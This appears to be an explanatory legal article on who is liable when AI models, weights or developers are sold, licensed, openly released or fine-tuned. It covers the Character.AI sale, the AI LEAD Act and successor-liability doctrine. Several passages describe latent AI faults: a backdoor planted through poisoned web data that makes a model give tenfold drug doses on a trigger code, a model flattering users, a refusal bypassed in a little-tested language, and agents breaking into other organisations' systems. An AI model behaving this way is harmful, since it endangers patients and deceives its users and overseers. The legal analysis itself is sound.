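# Successor liability when AI models, weights or developers change hands

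## How a model changes hands and what a latent hazard is

Successor liability makes the buyer of a business liable for debts or harm that trace back to the seller, even though the buyer never agreed to take them on. Courts developed the doctrine largely in disputes over unpaid bills and defective machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem because a model can carry a fault that nobody notices until the model, or the company that made it, has passed to someone else. A model can also change hands without the sale of a business. If the fault then injures someone, the legal question is whether the original developer, the buyer, a party that altered the model along the way, or nobody should pay.

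### What a model consists of

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, very large mathematical formulas whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training program, not an engineer, adjusts the weights step by step until the model does well on a large body of example data. Revera's *Valuing an AI Asset in M&A*, a law firm's guide for investors, divides an AI product into four parts: the architecture (the layout of the network), the weights, the data sets, and the tools and scripts the developer uses to train the model. Researchers have published most architectures, so most of the economic value is in the weights.

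Weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. The copy works as well as the original, so a developer can give the weights to another party and still have them, which the seller of a factory cannot do. A developer that offers its model only over the internet keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers see only the model's answers. A customer that installs the model on its own machines usually gets practical access to the weights.

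Developers build a model's general abilities in a first, expensive stage of training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on new data, such as medical reports, usually with far less computation. A company can also leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to the company's own documents, which the model draws on when it answers. In Revera's view, such a company is not a model developer in the legal sense.

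### Routes to a new holder

In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the developer's shares, but the same company still owns the weights, employs the staff and owes the debts, so an injured person sues the same defendant as before. The new shareholder does not normally owe those debts itself, but its shares can lose their value. A merger combines two companies into one. Under section 259 of the Delaware Code (2025), which governs many US companies, every merging company except the survivor ceases to exist separately, and the survivor takes on the others' debts and liabilities as if it had incurred them itself.

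In an asset purchase, by contrast, the buyer picks what it wants, such as the weights, the code and the customer contracts, and leaves the company itself with the seller. Debts and legal claims stay there too unless the buyer agrees to assume them. This is much of the attraction, and the law firm Freshfields advises that a buyer worried about the seller's liabilities is often better off buying assets than stock. Successor liability consists mostly of exceptions to a general rule. Judge Read stated that rule in a New York opinion: a company that buys another's assets is not liable for the seller's torts (civil wrongs such as causing an injury), subject to four exceptions.

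In an asset purchase, the contract's list of assets determines what the buyer receives. Revera warns that a buyer who gets the weights without the training tools has only a snapshot of the model and cannot develop it further. Such a buyer may also struggle to repair a fault discovered after the sale, even years later.

Since 2024 large technology firms have often preferred a looser arrangement, the licence-and-hire deal, in which they hire a start-up's founders and leading engineers and pay to license its technology without buying the company. Legal writers also call this a "reverse acquihire" or, as in Hutchinson's *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (2026), a "pracquisition". Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left for Microsoft, according to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*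 (2026), and Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection immediately used the money to pay off its investors and continued as a separate company with new managers and a new line of business. Amazon, Google and Meta then made similar deals. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI and license its technology for roughly $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

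In such a deal, the know-how and a right to use the technology change hands. The company continues with its remaining staff and its past, and it usually keeps the model too, because many of the licences are non-exclusive. Hutchinson and Fridman focus mainly on antitrust law, since firms use the structure to avoid merger review. The structure also creates a problem for liability, because the engineers who best understand a fault may work for one company while the claims over it lie against another, which may have little money left.

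Character.AI, a start-up whose app lets people talk with AI-generated characters, has been through a licence-and-hire deal and is now in a bankruptcy sale. In August 2024 Google rehired its two founders and licensed some of its technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, the apps and the AI models. The bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney is to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property and for certain legal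 claims. The bankruptcy court in Delaware must still approve both sales and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If both sales close, Smirks and Pangs, Google and Disney will all hold rights to technology from the same failed developer.

A bankruptcy sale of this sort is an asset purchase supervised by a court. US law also lets the bankrupt company sell assets "free and clear" of claims against them, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) counts among the key rights of a company in bankruptcy. People with existing claims then seek payment from the old company and the proceeds of the sale. It is harder to say how far such a sale protects the buyer against someone whom the product injures only later.

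The seller's promises may not pass to the buyer either. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to the Character.AI sale, arguing that the buyer should have to keep the original privacy commitments to users. The standard contract that Character.AI filed in November for bidders offered the app and the company's other assets "as is" and contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). "As is" terms leave a buyer with little recourse against the seller if the models turn out to be faulty.

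A model can change hands without a buyer through open release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer often keeps the training data and tools, along with its staff and money. The files usually come with a licence, but the terms vary. Falcon, a model from the Abu Dhabi institute TII, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the licences for some versions of the French company Mistral's models restrict commercial use. The developer may not have a complete record of who holds copies, and it cannot recall them.

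Finally, another party can change the model by fine-tuning it. This modifier (a "downstream modifier" in EU guidance) may start from openly released weights or a licensed copy, or may send its data to a developer that does the fine-tuning on the developer's own computers. The modifier then has a new version of the model, and the original remains unchanged. Most knowledge of how the original was made stays with its developer. Revera lists four parties that may claim rights in the new version: the original developer, the modifier, the supplier of the new data, and the customer for whom the modifier did the work. If the new version causes harm, an injured person may seek compensation from the same four parties.

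### Latent hazards

A latent hazard is a fault that a model already has when it changes hands and that ordinary use and testing have not revealed. A fault that a modifier introduces later is a new fault, not a latent hazard. A danger that is already widely known is not latent either. For example, families had sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers well before the auction, so the buyer could not plausibly call that danger hidden, though the models may have other faults that are.

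Some latent hazards are behaviours that the model learned in training and that its developer did not want. The clearest example is a backdoor, where someone plants documents in the training data so that a coding model learns to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and sound code otherwise. A model can also learn bad behaviour without anyone intending harm. It may learn to agree with whatever users propose because the people who rated its answers in training liked agreement. Since the behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, an engineer cannot find it by reading the weights, and it is disputed how well testing can detect it before a purchase.

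Weak safeguards are a different kind of fault. A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, and find that the model refuses in every test. Then a user makes the same request in a language the testers hardly tried, and the model answers. The model had the dangerous knowledge all along, and the developer had overestimated the safeguards.

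The third source of trouble is legal defects in the training data, which can exist even in a model that works perfectly. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US copyright case, the court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that assembling a training collection from pirated copies was not. A start-up could sell a model trained on such a collection without telling the buyer. Katten's *AI Deals Call For Tailored Approach To Address Hidden Risks* (2026) says that a buyer of a model trained on contested data "may also acquire significant latent liability". The injured party is an author or publisher, who may never have used the model. The buyer cannot easily remove the offending material, because making a model forget particular data takes substantial retraining.

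### Inherited liability and own liability

Inherited liability is a buyer's liability for what the seller did, such as the copies it sold or the injuries it had already caused. Own liability is a buyer's liability for what it does with the model after the transfer, even if the fault existed before the transfer. An asset purchase may protect the buyer from inherited liability, but if the buyer then offers the model to the public, it is liable for doing so like any other supplier. A buyer that switches the model off on the first day has almost no own liability, but an injured customer of the seller may still try to hold it liable for what the seller did.

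The litigation over Character.AI shows how easily successor liability can be confused with liability for a company's own acts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of the app's characters, died by suicide in February 2024. Google made its licence-and-hire deal with Character.AI six months later, but the court let the case against Google proceed on allegations about Google's own acts, not as a successor claim. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, the allegations were that the underlying model began at Google, that Google helped build its models into the app, and that it supplied cloud computing. Google answered that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app, according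 to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this suit and those of other families, with no admission of liability in the filings, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

The families' claims included both negligence and product liability, which require different proof. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, and the injured person has to prove that failure. Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness, so even a careful maker can be held liable. This difference matters a great deal for latent hazards, because a developer or buyer may have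 tested a model carefully and still missed the fault.

When several parties are liable for the same injury, the law may make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them. The party that pays can usually seek a share from the others, but it bears the loss if they have no money. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's loss. Sellers often give one to buyers, and Katten suggests specific indemnities for the risks of AI training data. An indemnity only shifts the cost between the two companies, so the victim can still sue the buyer, and the buyer recovers nothing from a seller that has since dissolved.

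### A running example

Company A trains a model that answers questions on many subjects, including medicines. Part of the training data comes from the open web, where an outsider has planted several hundred pages of false text. The model learns a backdoor from these pages. When a question about a drug contains a certain product code, the model gives a dose ten times too high. Otherwise it answers well. A tests the model before supplying it to anyone, but none of the tests include the code, so A doesn't discover the backdoor.

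In one version of the story, A installs the model at a clinic and later sells its business to company B in an asset purchase. B acquires the weights, the code, the brand and the contract with the clinic, while A continues to exist and keeps the purchase price. Neither company knows of the backdoor. B keeps the clinic's service running with the weights unchanged. A year later, a nurse pastes in a note that contains the product code and passes on the answer, and a patient, D, suffers lasting kidney damage. D could argue that B must answer for A's original supply of a faulty model (inherited liability) or that B itself went on supplying one (own liability).

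In the other branch, A publishes the weights free of charge instead of selling them, under a licence that disclaims all responsibility for what the model does. Company C, a small software firm, downloads them, fine-tunes the model on hospital records and supplies its version to the same clinic. C does not know that the product code has any special effect. D receives the same wrong dose and suffers the same injury, and nobody can readily tell whether C's fine-tuning left the backdoor unchanged or made it easier to trigger.

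## The view that the original developer should keep answering

On this view, a developer that sells or gives away a model must still pay if a fault that was already in the model later injures someone, however many companies have owned or run it in between. Few supporters discuss company sales directly. They argue about whether an AI developer should pay when its product harms a stranger, and their reasons apply with little change to a model that has changed hands.

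### Why the developer

The original developer could usually have prevented the fault most cheaply. In the running example, company A chose to train on pages from the open web, decided how to filter them and designed the tests. Company B and the clinic received finished weights. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in A's position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on it. Suppose A could catch the planted pages with $100,000 of better filtering. If it doesn't spend that money and fifty customers each spend $20,000 looking for backdoors, the customers spend $1 million in total and may still find nothing.

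Developers also know more than anyone else about how their models behave and where the safeguards are weak. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), bases much of the case for developer liability on this knowledge. Regulators cannot write reliable safety rules while the technical problems remain unsolved, so Weil would make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose the precautions. Following best practice would be no defence, because it may not be good enough.

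Weil mainly criticizes negligence, the only route to compensation that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law. After a car accident, a court examines whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would probably check whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, and would not consider whether the developer should have released a model it understood so poorly. Weil would therefore apply the strict liability that already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

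The developer earned the first revenue from the model and, in a sale, also receives the price. If A's liability ended at the sale, A would keep both while the injured patient, D, bore the loss from the backdoor. Critics reply that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its harms, the developer and its customers can cover the harms through higher prices. Liability would hold back a release only when the expected harm came close to the benefit, and Weil thinks developers should hesitate at that point.

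The view has support from both parties in Washington. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, called AI agents a product and said that, for serious harm, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". A year earlier, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley had compared AI with a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer. Groups endorsing the bill include parents' organisations, the campaign group Encode AI and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more lawsuits.

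### Product liability after a resale

The toy car comparison relies on an old rule of US law that a maker's liability does not depend on who owns the product now, or on any contract between the maker and the injured person. Courts look mainly at the product's condition when it left the maker's hands. If a lathe leaves the factory with a cracked guard and has three owners before it injures a worker, the worker can still sue the manufacturer. In a 1944 opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California defended strict liability on the practical ground that an injured person can seldom identify the cause of a defect, because only the manufacturer knows the manufacturing process.

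Product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary, but judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of case law that the American Law Institute publishes as guidance. Under the Second Restatement, from 1965, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, which gives the maker a defence when someone alters it later. Many courts limit this defence by holding makers liable for alterations they should have foreseen, such as a factory removing a guard that slows work. Developers who publish weights generally expect people to fine-tune them, so they would struggle to call fine-tuning unforeseeable, but they could still argue that a particular change caused the harm.

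Makers can also argue in their defense that nobody could have known of the risk at the time of sale. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that the Third Restatement of 1998 moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence. The court weighs a design's foreseeable dangers against the cost of a safer design, so unforeseeable dangers do not count. Manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, remain under strict liability.

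A backdoor from planted web pages has features of both a manufacturing defect and a design defect. A never intended its model to recommend tenfold doses, which suggests a manufacturing defect. But every copy has the fault, and it comes from A's choice of data, which suggests a design defect. If the court treated it as a design defect, A would argue it could not have known about the product code. D would reply that poisoned training data is a familiar danger, even if nobody knew of these particular pages.

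Many states also require a maker to warn people about dangers it discovers after the sale. Under the Third Restatement, this duty arises when the maker knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people who need a warning, and can give them one they can act on. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. If A learned of the backdoor a month after selling its business, it could easily tell B and the clinic. After an open release, A would have no list of the people running copies, though it could post a notice where it published the weights.

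All of this assumes that a model is legally a product. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if models are products, the doctrine would not cover many open releases, because it generally applies only to products sold or distributed commercially.

### The AI LEAD Act

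A bill in the US Senate would settle the question by treating every AI system as a product. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. Its definition of harm covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress.

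Under Section 101, a developer can be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. A developer can still use the unknown-risk defence against a warnings claim, because the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge at the time, when the system left its control. A careless-design claim usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. But a developer is strictly liable for a defective condition even if it "exercised all possible care" and never dealt with the claimant, so a victim of a latent hazard would rely on this ground. The bill doesn't define "defective condition", so a court could still consider foreseeability when interpreting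 the term.

Other provisions fit the ways models fail. "Design" includes the choice of training data, the testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not treat a surprising behaviour as separate from the design. In a careless-design case, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, the court may infer a defect without proof of the specific one. This would help a claimant whose experts cannot find the fault among billions of weights.

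The bill's alteration defence is much narrower than the ordinary one. A developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. This is a deliberate change by a deployer (a party that uses or operates the system) that alters the system's purpose, use, function or design, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the system left its control. A change that only reduces risk does not count. A deployer that makes a substantial modification, or intentionally misuses the system, becomes liable as a developer.

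The AI LEAD Act bears most directly on sales through its definition of "developer", which covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system for their own use or someone else's. Read literally, "owns" would make B a developer from the day it acquired the weights, and strictly liable for a defect that came from A's training. Nothing in the bill would release A, so D could sue both. The bill does not specify when a party must own the system, so it is less clear whether B would also be liable for an injury that happened before the purchase. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, repeats "owns" without explaining it. The sponsors may not have had company sales in mind.

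A licensee would have more protection than an owner. Section 102 protects a deployer "licensing" a system from liability that rests solely on its owning or using the system. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large firm could try to rely on this protection, while a company that bought the weights outright probably could not. But section 302 overrides the protection and allows a deployer to be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach. The deployer then owes whatever the developer would have owed, and can seek reimbursement from it. So if the start-up later ran out of money, a large firm that used the model could become liable. When the developer is before the court and able to pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong itself.

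Section 201 voids terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability under the bill, whether they appear in a contract between a developer and a deployer or in terms and conditions. Developers therefore could not rely on the blanket disclaimers common in open licences. An indemnity between a seller and a buyer would probably remain valid, because it leaves the victim's rights intact.

Claimants would have four years from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill sets no final cut-off date, which suits faults that surface years after a sale. It would also apply to any suit started after enactment, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that this could be unfair to defendants and raise constitutional problems. A developer that sold its model years ago, at a price that did not reflect such claims,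 would have good reason to object. The bill contains no duty to warn after a sale, so any such duty on a developer that discovers a fault later would have to come from state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

The Senate has made little progress with the AI LEAD Act. In June 2026, the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 still listed the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King had become cosponsors in March, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page showed no votes by August. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

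Lawmakers have meanwhile turned to other proposals. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design, which would not cover a developer that tested carefully and missed a backdoor. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senate negotiators were also working on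 a duty of care in September, in a draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care is a negligence standard, so neither of the last two drafts would go as far as Weil wants.

### The European dispute

In Europe the argument has been more about proof than strict liability. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, describes it as a fault-based framework, in which the victim usually has to prove the damage, someone's fault and the causal link between them. Evidence of fault and causation is hard to get when the system is opaque. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed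 the causal link. The directive would have helped D find out whether A tested its model properly, but it would not have made A pay for harm from a defect that proper testing would have missed.

The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The argument reopened after AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the development and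 testing of models. Van Sparrentak argued that if a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela explained to Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the EU's AI Act and its revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that its critics want more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese rivals. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for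 Advanced AI?*).

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has the stronger argument on one point in this exchange, because a fine under the AI Act punishes the company but doesn't compensate the victim. The Product Liability Directive does offer victims compensation, so Síkela's reply is stronger than Kokalari's, although victims may still struggle to prove their case. The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Soares reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections of AI with mandatory testing and liability requirements.

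### Objections to the view

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, points out that a developer cannot predict which false answer a model will give to a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. A developer may still know in general that its model will sometimes fail. The paper argues that this knowledge is enough to create some duty of care, but not enough to show how to divide the blame when several people and systems contributed to a failure.

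To show how far a simple rule of strict liability could reach, Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI tutor that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's crypto wallet. The tutor did nothing wrong, and hardly any court would make its developer pay. The developer also couldn't easily prevent such misuse without withholding a useful service from everyone else. Weil, who also sees limits to liability, thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable when someone does harm with a somewhat modified version of its open model, but not when the release merely pushes a rival into rushing out a dangerous product.

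The tutor case is a good objection to liability for every later use, but a much weaker one to liability for latent hazards. The person who triggers a backdoor may be using the model exactly as the developer intended, and the harm comes from a fault that the developer's own training put there. For such cases Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In practice, Ramakrishnan and Weil would then disagree only about developers that can show they took reasonable care, though many latent hazards will involve such developers. Ramakrishnan also worries more broadly that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which would be especially harmful if only the developer can find them.

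Another objection draws on the essay *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es, which argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to the harm. A developer controls the training data, but once it has sold the model, it does not decide which hospital uses the answers or whether a nurse checks them, and it cannot switch the service off. The party that could most easily have prevented a fault during training may therefore be unable to limit the damage years later. This objection supports making B share the liability, but it doesn't excuse A for the original fault.

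Companies that fine-tune a model make it even harder for the original developer to control. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that these companies can improve the model's dangerous abilities or weaken its safety features, and that there are a great many of them. One option is to require the original developer to reduce these risks, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. The developer could enforce such limits if it does the fine-tuning on its own computers, but if it has published the weights, it can put the limits in the licence but has little power to enforce them.

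Finally, the developer may no longer exist. After an asset purchase, A might distribute the sale price to its shareholders and dissolve before anyone is hurt. Weil's framework now includes compulsory liability insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance would help D only if the policy still covered claims after A had dissolved.

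### Who would pay for D's injury

If A sold its business to B, D would have a fairly good claim against A. The weights at the clinic never changed, so A could not blame an alteration. Proof of careful testing might defeat a negligence claim. Under strict product liability, the result would depend on whether the state's courts treat a model as a product and a backdoor as a manufacturing defect. The AI LEAD Act would remove most of this uncertainty, leaving A to argue mainly about the meaning of "defective condition". D could also sue B as the owner.

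If A published the weights instead, D would find it harder to hold A liable under current law, because A never sold anything. Under the AI LEAD Act, publishing the weights would probably count as distribution. A's licence allowed fine-tuning, so company C's work on the hospital records would not be a substantial modification. Even if the licence had forbidden fine-tuning, A would escape strict liability only if the fine-tuning alone had caused the wrong dose, but the backdoor came from A's own training data. The licence's disclaimer would not protect A either. C would probably count as a developer too, because the bill treats fine-tuning as part of design.

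The clinic is a deployer because it uses the system in its business. If A had dissolved and C had no money, section 302 would let D recover from the clinic, which took no part in training the model. The clinic could seek reimbursement from A, but A would no longer exist.

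## The view that liability should follow the business to its buyer

If company A has sold its model and dissolved, the injured patient, D, can hardly collect anything from it. Company B now has A's weights, brand and paying customers. Supporters of successor liability argue that B should take over A's debts to injured people along with A's income, because otherwise a developer could avoid paying its victims by selling its assets and closing down.

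### Why the buyer

*Successor Liability in Asset Acquisition Transactions* (Hirschoff, Lawrence and Peters, 2019) explains that a company that sells its whole business often dissolves soon afterwards and distributes the proceeds to its owners. Under company law, an injured person can then sue the owners, but each owes at most what it received, and the company can shorten the time limit for claims by publishing a notice in a newspaper. Someone injured by the product years later may have nobody to sue, even though the same business is still running under a new owner. The paper, written for lawyers who plan company sales, lists this gap among the main reasons courts have widened the liability of buyers.

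Supporters also point out that a buyer can protect itself through the price. Suppose A's business would sell for $50 million free of claims, and B expects $5 million of claims from A's past sales. If the claims follow the business, B offers $45 million, so A's owners pay for the harm through the lower price. If the claims stay with a company that is about to dissolve, B offers $50 million, the owners keep all of it, and the victims' $5 million of claims go unpaid. B is equally well off under both rules if its estimate is right.

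A latent hazard is much harder to estimate because neither company knows of the fault. B can still allow for the usual number of bad surprises, or buy insurance. Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements*, a law firm's guide, recommends "tail coverage", a policy that pays for events before the sale that come to light afterwards. Such a policy would probably cover a wrong dose that a patient received before the sale, but perhaps not one received a year after it. Taft considers a seller that stays in business and can pay its own debts to be the best protection. It adds that sellers able to promise this are the least likely to cause a successor problem, while desperate sellers tend to offer the bargains.

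### Buying the company itself

A merger already does what supporters of this view want, because claims pass to the surviving company. In a share purchase, a claimant can still sue the acquired company but cannot normally recover from the buyer's own assets.

The leading case on that protection is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the federal government wanted the parent of a chemical company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the parent liable if it has misused the subsidiary's separate legal form, for example to commit fraud. The parent is also liable for its own acts if it ran the polluting operations itself.

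Buyers of AI companies may often lose this protection through their own conduct. If B buys A's shares and leaves A to run the model, D can recover only from A. But if B moves the weights to its own computers and B's engineers decide which safeguards the model runs with, B is itself supplying the model, and D can pursue B directly without piercing the corporate veil. B also can't safely strip A of its valuable assets by moving them to another company in the group, because the rules for asset purchases also apply to those transfers, as Hirschoff and colleagues note.

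### The four exceptions in an asset purchase

An asset buyer starts in a better position because, as a general rule, it does not take on the seller's debts. The sale contract usually lists the debts that the buyer accepts, such as unpaid supplier bills, and excludes the rest. The exclusion binds the seller and buyer but not third parties with claims against the seller, so a court can still make the buyer pay those claims under one of four exceptions to the general rule.

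B is liable if it agreed to take on the debt, and a court can infer such an agreement from what B said and did. Taft warns that companies like to reassure customers by calling a sale "a seamless continuation" of the business, and that these messages can later be used as evidence against the buyer. B is also liable if the parties made the sale to defraud A's creditors, for instance by transferring the weights to a friendly company at a nominal price.

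The exception that courts cite most often is the de facto merger, a deal that the parties wrote as an asset purchase but that works like a merger. In *Campbell v. WeCare Organics* (2025), a Pennsylvania appeals court applied the exception to an unpaid contractor. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon, Jonathan Campbell hauled waste for a company called WeCare, which sold its core business to Denali Water Solutions in 2016 but kept its debt to Campbell. The court weighed four factors:

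- whether the seller's owners have an ownership interest in the buyer
- whether the seller stopped its ordinary business and dissolved as soon as it could
- whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep the business running without a break
- whether management, staff, premises and operations stayed the same

Denali conceded the last two. Campbell argued that Denali had also met the ownership factor by giving WeCare's founder a three-year job as an executive. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court reversed because the job gave the founder no shares in Denali. In its view, the doctrine exists to stop a seller's owners from using a sale to shed the debts while keeping the benefits of the assets, and an owner who takes cash and a salary hasn't clearly done that. The appeals court also found a real dispute over whether WeCare had stopped trading, since WeCare had kept some customers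 and equipment and told its suppliers five months after the sale that it was preparing for the coming season. It sent the case back to the trial court.

The fourth exception, "mere continuation", covers a buyer that is the old company under a new legal identity. In *Avamer 57 Fee v. Hunter Boot USA* (2025), a landlord sued two separate companies for unpaid rent after they bought Hunter Boot's assets without taking over its lease. The trial court dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a New York appeals court then looked at whether nearly all the assets had moved, whether the seller had effectively ceased to exist, and whether the buyer had kept the name, the people and the operations. The appeals court let the claim go ahead, West reports in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*. A seller therefore can't be sure of defeating a claim by splitting its business between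 buyers.

States differ on how much common ownership matters. Indiana's Supreme Court requires it for both the de facto merger and the mere continuation exceptions, according to Justia's *New Nello Operating Co., Inc. v. CompressAir*. Reed Smith's list of New York's factors does not include it. According to Taft, Delaware courts use the de facto merger doctrine sparingly, and Texas has abolished successor liability for debts that the buyer did not assume. In a product case, the court usually applies the law of the place where the injury happened, even if the sale contract chose a different law. An AI service can injure people in every state where it has users, so its buyer could face both the broadest and the narrowest versions of the doctrine at once.

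The uncertainty has grown with the number of disputes. Hirschoff and colleagues searched a legal database for successor liability decisions that mention a de facto merger and found 266 in the five years to June 1998 and 755 in the five years to June 2018. Both figures include cases the buyer won. They quote the law professor John Matheson, who calls this body of law "not only a trap for the unwary, but a trap for the very wary". This uncertainty is a serious problem for the pricing argument, because a buyer can hardly discount the price correctly if its lawyers cannot tell whether it will owe anything.

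### The wider rules for defective products

The traditional exceptions do little for an injured person when an unrelated buyer pays cash for the business. In the 1970s two state supreme courts went further. Michigan's court held in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty* (1976) that a buyer could be liable for an injury from a power press that the old company had made, even though the buyer had paid in cash. It saw no reason why compensation for an injured worker should depend on whether the seller's owners received cash or shares. Under this "continuity of enterprise" rule, the court considers whether the business carried on much as before and whether the old company closed, but does not require the buyer and seller to have owners in common. In 1999 the same court limited the rule to cases where the injured person can no longer sue the seller.

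California's Supreme Court adopted the "product-line" rule in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder months after its maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer went on making the same ladders under the Alad name, with the same staff and customer list. The court gave three reasons for holding the buyer strictly liable for the old ladder. The purchase had helped destroy Ray's chance of compensation from the maker. The buyer could spread the cost of such injuries over its own sales, as the maker had done. And it was fair for the buyer to bear this liability because it was benefiting from the maker's good name.

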